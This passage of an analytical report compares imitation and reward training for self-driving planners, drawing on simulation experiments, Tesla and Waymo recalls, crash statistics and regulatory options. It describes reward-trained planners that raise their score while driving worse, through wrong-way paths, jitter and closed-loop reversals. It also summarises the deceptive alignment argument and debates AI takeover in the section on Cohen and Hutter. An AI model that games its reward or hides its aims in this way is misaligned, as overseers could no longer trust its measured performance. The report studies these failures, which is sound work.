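| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

With the anchor, at-fault collisions fell by about two thirds, to well below the rate for imitation on the whole dataset, but off-road events doubled and the share of trips without any incident barely changed. Whether the anchored policy is safer therefore depends on how severe each kind of event is. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% without the anchor to 2.0% with it. Because there were also fewer collisions overall, severe ones became about 40 times rarer, although so few remained that the exact ratio means little.

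The extra off-road events are harder to judge because some may come from the recordings. When the researchers replayed the human drives exactly, the simulator counted 0.8% of them as off-road. That rose to 1.2% when they rounded each movement to the nearest one available to the policies. A policy that follows human paths more closely could reproduce these events, whether they are real contacts with the kerb or errors in the map.

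Adding the anchor improved both fidelity and safety. The average distance from the human's position fell from 14.1 to 5.9 m, and the Sim Agents realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725. However, the imitation policy had the best realism score and still crashed more than the anchored policies.

### Predictability as a safety property

The anchor helps because road safety depends partly on what other people expect. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can keep left or keep right, but only if both follow the same rule. Self-play rewards any rule that the copies share, including ones that no person follows. Without an anchor, the policy's at-fault collision rate was 1.5 percentage points higher among replayed humans than among copies of itself. With 30 minutes of human data, the difference was about 0.2 points.

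Self-play also did not teach the policy to drive at a human pace. The unanchored policy finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average, against 6.4 seconds for the anchored one, and it drove through narrow gaps. Self-play trains copies of the policy to handle such driving, but human drivers may not expect it. Excessive caution can be just as surprising. In one scene that Lu and colleagues illustrate, the reward-only policy slowed down inside a junction and the car behind ran into it. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 m before braking. Drivers often follow more closely than that because they assume the car ahead will behave as usual.

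Replayed traffic is a flawed test of this property, since a real driver would often have braked. It penalizes any departure from the recorded car's timing, even one that other people would easily accommodate. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined for their combined policy, another car hit the policy's car because it was no longer where the recorded car had been. The same was true of 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation. Replay can also make a policy look safer than it is. Policies that the self-play researchers trained directly against replayed humans had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with replayed humans, but in 0.8 to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves.

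A harder test used the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths and included cars that react. These cars follow IDM, a rule that keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead.

| Policy | At fault, replayed humans (%) | At fault, reacting traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| With 30-minute anchor | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| With 3-hour anchor | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| With 30-hour anchor | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The anchor's advantage is smaller when other cars can respond, and with three hours of data it nearly disappears. In these difficult scenes, the imitation policy trained on the full dataset had an at-fault rate of 2.7% among replayed humans, about the same as the anchored policies, so their large lead over imitation in ordinary scenes does not carry over. None of these experiments tested the policy on a road with people, only among replayed human drivers and IDM cars.

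### A higher score without better driving

Training on outcome-based rewards can raise the score without improving the driving. Zhu and colleagues first showed that NAVSIM's score, PDMS, allows this. They took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways by up to 3.5 m, keeping the speeds the same. In 42 pairs, the shifted path went against the direction of traffic, for 8.8 m on average, but hit nothing and stayed on the drivable surface. The two paths' PDMS differed by an average of 0.00002. PDMS gives driving direction no weight, so a wrong-way path loses points only if something else goes wrong. If direction had been one of the multiplied terms, as it is in the extended score, the shifted paths would have lost 0.80 on average.

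They then examined released planners with two versions, one trained by imitation and the other trained further with a reward based on this score. Heading jitter measures how much a planned path wobbles by adding up the changes in its rate of turn.

| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (radians) | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
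| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.863 → 0.851 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.813 → 0.827 |

ReCogDrive-2B gained four points of PDMS, but its plans followed the correct direction less often and had more than three times as much jitter. The fall in direction compliance is real but small. The increase in jitter is large, though a passenger might not feel most of it, because NAVSIM passes each plan through a simulated controller that smooths it before scoring. ReCogDrive-2B's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The smoothing also explains why the reward did not discourage jitter. Removing about 70% of the jitter from another reward-trained system's plans changed its PDMS by less than 0.01.

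NoRD is the counterexample, because it had the largest gain in PDMS and also improved in direction compliance, lane keeping and jitter. Its imitation version was much weaker than the others, so it had more real errors to correct. After reward training, 92.3% of its plans stayed on the road without a collision, up from 81.7%, and its average planned speed fell. NoRD also chooses from a fixed list of paths taken from human driving, which rules out many strange plans. Zhu and colleagues mention this as a possible protection that nobody has yet tested.

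The two cases differ on the extended NAVSIM score. On its two-stage test, NoRD rose from 0.178 to 0.257, while ReCogDrive-2B went from 0.278 to 0.270, a change within the noise. Qwen-Drive's score also stayed level.

### Gains that reversed in closed loop

All these rewards were computed on a single four-second plan. To test whether the gains held when a planner's earlier plans affected the situations it faced next, Zhu and colleagues ran the same pairs in a closed-loop simulator for four seconds, with a new plan every half second. They used 288 scenes in which a different planner had tended to fail. They moved the car in two ways. In one, a controller steered a simulated vehicle along the plan. In the other, which they call playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at the planned positions.

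| Planner | PDMS with a controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Reward training improved all four planners when they were run with a controller, but made three of them much worse under playback. After reward training, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 under playback.

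Part of the explanation lies in how successive plans fit together. Under playback, the car's change in speed from one plan to the next is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{change in speed} = \big[\,s_{\text{old}}(1.0) - s_{\text{old}}(0.5)\,\big] + \big[\,s_{\text{new}}(0.5) - s_{\text{old}}(1.0)\,\big]$$

where *s*(*r*) is the speed that a plan predicts *r* seconds after it begins, and the new plan begins half a second after the old one. The first bracket is the change that the old plan intended. The second is the new plan's revision of the speed for the same moment. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the reward-trained Qwen-Drive's plans predicted that the car would slow down. Yet each new plan raised the predicted speed for the same moment by 2.2 m/s on average, so the slowing kept being postponed. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the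 road at a junction. With a controller in between, the average upward revision was only 0.6 m/s.

This is a form of compounding error in planners trained on outcomes. The reward scored each plan from a position a human driver had reached, so it never measured the combined effect of successive plans. When the researchers had the car follow Qwen-Drive's first plan to the end, the choice between playback and the controller made almost no difference to the reward-trained version. The reversal appeared only with repeated planning. Qwen-Drive had the largest reversal, even though its reward included a term for staying close to the recorded human path and its jitter and direction compliance had hardly changed.

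Playback is the less realistic of the two arrangements, because a real car has a controller and cannot jump to a planned position. So the experiment doesn't show that reward training makes cars more dangerous on the road. But the simulator was released with playback as its setting, and a developer who left it unchanged would have concluded that reward training had ruined three good planners.

### Behaviour the reward does not count

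In these experiments, rewards improved most of what they measured, and the harm tended to appear in behaviour they left out. Further tests by the same researchers support this pattern. When Tang and colleagues removed the speed-limit term from Plan-R1's reward, its compliance score dropped to 92.3, below the 96.6 that imitation alone had achieved, and its progress score rose to 98.0. Although it was still anchored to human driving, the planner rewarded for progress had learned to speed more than one that only copied people who sped. Lu and colleagues' reward contained no traffic rules. Of the 40 failures they examined for the combined policy, 7 began when the car strayed into another lane or merged badly, compared with none of the 40 for closed-loop imitation.

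Adding the missing term to the target can work once someone has identified it. TOAD, another system in the study by Zhu and colleagues, searches for plans with a high predicted score while the car drives. On difficult scenes, one round of searching for the highest predicted PDMS raised actual PDMS by 0.008, while direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. A version of TOAD whose target included direction did not show this drop, although it also differed in other ways.

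*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, takes this approach much further by not imitating human paths at all, though human logs supplied the scenes and the training destinations. Its driving policy learned entirely from a reward, with penalties for serious events and six further measures of safety, compliance and comfort multiplied together. A second network then learned to reproduce that policy's paths from camera images. The final planner scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for the human driver. A planner can evidently reach a high PDMS without imitating human paths, but scoring above the human driver is little evidence that it is safer. For use on real roads, Xiaomi's engineers also had the policy control some of the surrounding cars during training, because replayed and rule-based traffic does not respond as real drivers do.

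The experiments suggest that demonstrations and rewards are useful for different things. Policies can learn habits from demonstrations that designers would struggle to list, such as a normal pace or which gaps to leave alone. Rewards can correct what policies learn badly from demonstrations, either because people seldom get into the situation or because they commonly misbehave in it. Fidelity scores can therefore be useful even for policies that were not trained on them. The unanchored self-play policy was on average 13.3 m from the human's position along the road but only 2.4 m across it, so it was taking roughly the human's route much too fast. Its reward could not have shown the excess speed, because arriving early earned the same +1.

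## What vehicles on public roads have shown

Simulated traffic only approximates how people react to an automated car, so the record from public roads matters even where it is less controlled than an experiment. That record consists of crashes, citations and recalls. It has no displacement error or other measure of imitation fidelity for the cars in service, so nobody can plot fidelity against outcomes as researchers did on nuPlan. But it does include cases where a car did something that people commonly do and a regulator had to decide whether that was a fault.

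### A human habit written into software

Many drivers slow to walking pace at a stop sign, see that the junction is clear and roll through. In October 2020 Tesla gave some of its cars the same habit. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function called "rolling stop" in a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta. The car could pass through a junction at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping if it met seven conditions:

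- the driver had enabled the function
- every approach to the junction had a stop sign
- the car was already travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- it had a sufficient view of the junction
- no road entering the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Claims Journal (2022) reported that drivers turned the function on by choosing a mode Tesla called "Assertive", and that rolling through appeared to violate state laws.

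The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. Tesla then recalled all 53,822 cars that had it and switched it off with a software update. The recall was formally voluntary, but the report lists the function as a defect because entering the junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla knew of no crash, injury or death related to the function in the 15 months since its release.

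A planner that rolled through stop signs would match recordings of drivers who do the same, and a count of crashes would not have revealed a problem. Only a measure that included traffic rules would have detected the behaviour. The lack of recorded crashes is weak evidence that the function was safe, because the report does not give the number of times cars used it, and a driver was there to brake. The case shows how US regulation treated a common human violation when a machine committed it. It does not show what a policy will learn from demonstrations, because Tesla's engineers programmed the rolling stops deliberately.

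### Driving on past school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that an Atlanta television station broadcast video in September 2025 of a driverless Waymo car going around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It noted that the car had passed near students getting off the bus, and judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

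The school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented 19 incidents using cameras on its buses. In an email to Waymo that November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked whether the company would stop driving while students travel to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall in December. Its chief safety officer, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), said Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but accepted that it should behave better around buses.

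Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The driving system had long included features to keep it from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterward, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the path because the system had classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

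The first event Waymo traced to this fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past the bus's stop arm. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, several weeks before it filed the recall. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

### What investigators know about the cause

The violations continued after the fix. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January 2026, while *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports 24. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, opened its own case on 23 January.

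The best-documented incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January, is reconstructed from video in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who gives cars guidance in uncertain situations. Another vehicle passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and one more vehicle followed.

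A person's wrong answer seems to have been the immediate cause of this incident. Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to its software incorrectly classifying the car as blocking the bus. That explanation doesn't fit this incident, so fixing that fault would not necessarily have prevented it. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden from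 the public.

The fact that most incidents came after the fix is limited evidence about whether it worked, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year when the query opened. To use invented numbers, if there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two thirds. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited, and schools close for the summer.

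The idea that the Waymo cars learned to pass buses from human driving is so far a conjecture. People do pass them, as the five other vehicles in Austin did, but neither Waymo's recall report nor the NTSB's account attributes the cars' behaviour to imitation, and the details count somewhat against it. The autumn incidents began after one software release, and in January the Waymo car stopped while others drove by. The changed prediction method may well have learned from recorded traffic, as such methods usually do, but Waymo does not say so. Even if the method did learn that way, the fault would be in misjudging what a bus would do, which is different from copying a driver who ignores the bus.

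### Floods and construction zones

Two later Waymo recalls also involve a car that continued when it should have stopped or kept out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and kept going. Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive if such roads may flood, while it worked on a permanent fix.

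Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps on two days in April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction on one day in May. Waymo said the system may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It suspended freeway driving until late June and changed the software to give construction zones more weight.

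According to the construction-zone and school-bus recalls, the system put a sensible aim, such as keeping clear of a hazard or getting out of a bus's way, ahead of a more important one. This resembles the reward-trained planners whose behaviour got worse wherever the reward had a gap, although Waymo hasn't disclosed how its system learned or set these priorities. Few people steer between cones into a closed lane, so the construction cases don't look like excessive imitation, and copying ordinary drivers more closely would probably have been safer there.

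### The crash record

Despite these faults, the vehicles have a much better crash record than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation, published an outside study in July 2026 as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places.

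Operators of automated cars had to report even trivial contact, while about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported. IIHS researchers therefore read 736 reports from several operators and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), their crash rate per mile was 68% below the human rate, and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below it. With only 64 crashes, chance alone gives the 68% figure a 95% range of roughly 59 to 75%, if the human rate is taken as exact.

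Waymo's own comparison is larger and more recent. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Those rates imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, so the 95% range for the reduction is about 79 to 85%. The figure for serious injuries or deaths is based on only three crashes against an expected 58, so its range is wider, about 85 to 99%. Waymo uses the methods of a peer-reviewed analysis that its researchers Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, when the total was 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction in that analysis was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

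The table gives the main types of injury crash in the data to June 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
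| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They bear on whether a car that drives unlike a person surprises the people behind it, as the reward-only policy did when it slowed inside a junction. In IIHS data reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. The smaller improvement is understandable, because a car has less control over the driver behind it. Since even that rate is below the human one, there is no sign that unusual driving has caused more rear-end crashes for Waymo than it has prevented.

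### Objections to the human benchmark

The comparison depends on how completely people report their crashes. Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes because it assumes that 32% of them are not reported to the police, a national estimate that may not suit each city. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Reporting may matter more for minor crashes. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this gap may reflect differences in which crashes count as reportable to the police. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though this was based on few miles.

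The unit of counting also matters. Waymo counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so a human benchmark has to count each vehicle in a crash, and the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Dividing the number of human crashes by total miles would make the human crash rate look 44% lower than it is on the same basis.

A deeper objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the human total includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo has compared its system with an attentive, sober driver in research on avoiding collisions, but not in these crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than the current mix of drivers in the same areas, but they don't show whether the cars crash less often than a careful driver would.

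Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways and includes little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. Although IIHS classified the crashes independently, it relied on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them.

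Finally, the results over 271 million miles are an average across many versions of the software. A new release can introduce a fault that barely changes that average, as the August 2025 release did.

### Driving more like people

During 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle and The Wall Street Journal described Waymo's cars in San Francisco as noticeably more assertive, and more like human drivers, than they had been. Waymo explained that overly passive cars obstruct traffic in a busy city, and that a car is easier to predict if it does what other drivers expect. In the self-play experiments, a small amount of human data made the policies less likely to hit replayed human drivers, which gives this reasoning some support. But assertive driving can also include illegal habits, as Tesla's "Assertive" mode did.

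Waymo's figures allow a rough check on whether crashes increased. Its website earlier listed 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, all driven before July 2025. By June 2026 the total was about 79 in 271.3 million miles. That leaves about 45 in the most recent 200 million miles, so the rate fell from 0.48 to about 0.22 per million. These figures make a large rise in serious crashes from the new style unlikely, but they don't show that assertive driving is safer, because the software, the mix of cities and perhaps the counting rules also changed.

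An older IIHS study suggests that driving like a person limits how safe an automated car can be. Researchers examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes and estimated how many would still happen if automated cars saw better than people and never became incapacitated, but took the same risks. Only about a third would be avoided, according to Automotive Fleet. To avoid the rest, the cars would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. IIHS projected these results from the causes of human crashes rather than measuring them in automated cars. Waymo's 68% reduction is about twice as large, which would be hard to explain if its cars made human choices with better sensors, though the two studies cover different roads and kinds of crash.

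### Fewer injuries and a broken rule

Waymo's good crash record is compatible with its school-bus violations because the two records count mostly different events. In Austin, the rates Waymo reports imply about 11 injury crashes in 21 million miles, compared with about 68 for human drivers over the same distance. During part of that period, the Austin school district recorded about two dozen illegal passes of school buses, none of which injured anyone.

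If one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child, two dozen passes would add 0.024 expected injuries, against 57 injury crashes avoided. Even an appalling risk of one in twenty would add about one injury. A fleet could therefore break this rule routinely and still keep nearly all of its advantage in injury crashes. The average would also not show that the added danger falls on children at bus stops, while the benefit is spread over everyone on the road.

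A low rate of pedestrian injuries also does not guarantee safety near schools. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

This evidence does not establish that Waymo's cars obey the school bus rule less often than human drivers do. That comparison requires the number of violations per stopped bus encountered for both groups, and the public counts don't include the number of encounters. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figures. The board then decided to recall the software even though no collision was on record.

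## Which measure should decide whether a system is deployed

Waymo's Safety Board recalled software that had broken a traffic rule without hurting anyone, which would be hard to justify if only injuries counted. A regulator deciding before launch must also choose which measures count, with much less data. One option is to judge systems by outcomes alone. Another is to require fidelity to human behaviour, or at least to limit departures from it. A third is to use outcomes as the standard for deployment and also review any departure from human behaviour that nobody can explain.

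### Judging by harm

Displacement error does not itself injure anyone, and a passenger who arrives safely has little reason to care whether a person would have taken the same line through a junction. Requiring a planner to drive like a human can also lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a planner that drives differently would cause half as many. If a regulator rejects the planner because of that difference, 60 more people will die over the next 10 billion miles.

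People are also imperfect examples to copy. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites a finding that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. A machine would not avoid all of those collisions, since it makes errors of its own, but copying people more closely is a poor way to remove human error. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive AI safely, makes a similar argument about ability, that there is no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to become more capable than the people it imitates.

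The best objection to deciding by outcome metrics is that harm is what matters, but it probably can't be measured well enough in time. An outcome score covers only the harms its designers included, and training a system on that score can make its behaviour worse on the harms they left out. A single average can also hide a risk that falls on one group, such as children at bus stops. The most serious harms are so rare that a test before launch is unlikely to contain any.

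### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car causes deaths at an unknown rate of *r* per mile, and a test of *n* miles ends without one. The chance of such a clean test is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

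To show that a car's death rate is no higher than a human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles, a developer needs about 250 million test miles without a death. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million.

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation with the US rate for 2013. The table gives their rates for human drivers and their two results for deaths. The other results come from applying their formulas to injuries and crashes. The last column assumes that the car's true rate equals the human rate.

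| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet that has some fatal crashes, as any large fleet eventually will, must drive much further to show that it is safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the same method would require about 5 billion miles, and even then the test would miss the difference about half the time.

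Fleets have grown since Waymo was a Google project with 55 test cars. Waymo drove about 200 million miles without a human driver in the year to June 2026, so it could now cover 250 million in about 15 months. But Waymo drove those miles after deciding to deploy. They also count towards a single software version only if the software doesn't change, and the August 2025 release showed that a new version can introduce a new fault.

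Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car at the start of the test. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers this unrealistic, since nobody would build an autonomous car without first taking many precautions. He and his colleagues instead ask how much the test miles add to the confidence developers already have.

Suppose, for example, that earlier evidence gives a 90% chance that a car causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it causes 3. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it has the higher death rate falls from 10% to 0.7%. That takes less than half the distance, but the result depends on the initial probabilities. If the two rates had been equally likely at first, the chance of the higher one would still be 5.7%.

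### What milder events and simulation can add

Injuries and minor crashes happen often enough to be counted within a few million miles. The UK consultation cites insurance claims as a way to count them. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population.

Using such figures to predict deaths requires an assumption about severity. American drivers in 2013 had about 70 reported injuries for every death, but an automated fleet need not have the same ratio. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, about one in 61 of its injury crashes caused a serious injury or a death, while the human benchmark implies about one in 18. The milder crashes therefore understated the cars' advantage in serious ones, although Waymo's ratio is based on only three serious crashes. Milder crashes would overstate the advantage of a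 car that rarely has minor collisions but sometimes drives into flood water at speed.

Simulation helps in another way, because it can repeat a rare situation thousands of times. The overall crash rate is

$$r = \sum_i e_i\, p_i$$

where *e*<sub>i</sub> is how often the car meets situation *i* per mile, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that it crashes there. Road data supply the first number and simulation the second. Suppose a child steps out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. If the car avoids the child in all 30,000 simulated encounters, the 3/*n* rule puts its chance of a collision below 1 in 10,000. This situation then adds at most one collision per billion miles. A road test would need 3 billion miles to include as many encounters.

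The calculation holds only if simulated children move like real ones and the simulated car detects them and brakes as the real car would. It also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list. The choice of simulator can change the result. In the right-angle turns described earlier, one simulator exactly reversed the ranking that another nearly preserved. Running an inaccurate simulator a hundred times more would narrow the range around its estimate without correcting the error.

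### Judging by resemblance

Fidelity might help where outcomes are hard to count. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defend an extreme version of this idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a system that imitates people well should not do so either.

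The argument is appealing because it doesn't require counting catastrophes, a test nobody can run. An earlier theorem gives it some mathematical support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help, and shows that these requests quickly become less frequent. The paper also proves that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. If a careful driver would almost never cause a certain kind of disaster, the theorem could limit the probability that the imitator causes one, even if the disaster never occurred in a test.

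Cohen and Hutter try to rebut six opposing arguments, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator that causes trouble. One is the "deceptive alignment" argument of Hubinger and colleagues, in which a system with its own aims behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. Such a system would match its demonstrations perfectly until it began pursuing those aims. One central disagreement is whether training on human behaviour would produce such a system.

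Another objection is that no human has had the power to kill everyone alone and at will, so the fact that no one has done it is little evidence of what a person with that power would do. Defenders can answer that many imitators would exist at once and limit one another, and that none would gain such power overnight. That may be right, but it relies on how power is distributed as well as on imitation.

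The argument also applies only to outcomes far outside human behaviour, such as extinction, and not to things people do, such as speeding, lying and driving carelessly. It covers only systems trained purely to imitate, whereas Cohen and colleagues describe all leading language models as reward-trained systems with a human anchor. Their work shows that this anchor can be weak.

A more everyday reason to value resemblance to human driving is predictability. One respondent to an earlier UK call for evidence warned that overly cautious automated cars might provoke people into driving more aggressively. But a car can be predictable without closely matching a recorded path, for instance by signalling early and braking gently. The case for fidelity therefore supports limiting strange behaviour more than it supports ranking systems by displacement error.

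### Outcomes first, with a review of departures

A combined rule uses both measures. The system must first meet a bar for crashes, injuries and rule violations. Reviewers then look for places where it behaves differently from careful people and ask the developer to explain why. A car may keep a longer gap than most drivers because that gives it more time to brake. If a planner's path wobbles three times as much after reward training, there is no obvious reason, and the wobble might be the first sign of a fault that hasn't yet caused a crash.

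The result of a fidelity test depends heavily on which drivers the system is compared with. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five other vehicles passed the school bus as well as the Waymo car, so a comparison with ordinary traffic might not have flagged the Waymo car, while a comparison with drivers who obey the rule would have. Whether Tesla's rolling stops passed would also have depended on the choice of reference drivers.

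The cost of reviewers is a serious objection. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and software flags one departure from human driving every 1,000 miles. At five minutes each, the 4,000 clips would occupy about nine full-time reviewers. If the software flagged a departure every 10 miles, the work would need almost 900. A developer would be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging until the number of clips was convenient, or to remove harmless differences from human driving just to avoid questions.

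Reviewers could also accept a plausible explanation for a dangerous habit. If careful people share the habit, it won't trigger a review, because it isn't a departure from human behavior. These weaknesses matter less than they would if fidelity alone decided, because the system must still meet the outcome bar. The combined rule is therefore the most defensible of the three, provided that a departure leads to an inquiry and not to automatic rejection, which would exclude a planner that is safer but behaves less like people. Nobody has yet tested how many faults such reviews would catch that outcome tests miss.

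### What the rules now ask

The main rules for automated vehicles combine requirements for outcomes, behaviour and process in different proportions, and none requires a car to match recorded human paths.

| Rule | Outcome | Behaviour | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Must drive safely and legally | Authorisation and yearly monitoring |
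| UK draft safety principles (2026) | No numerical target | Ten principles | Guide the authorisation decision |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | General comparison with a competent and careful driver | One accepted way to make that comparison | Safety management, safety case and monitoring |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer sets a target, with 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour suggested | Traffic rules, safe distances, response to hazards | Safety management and reporting |

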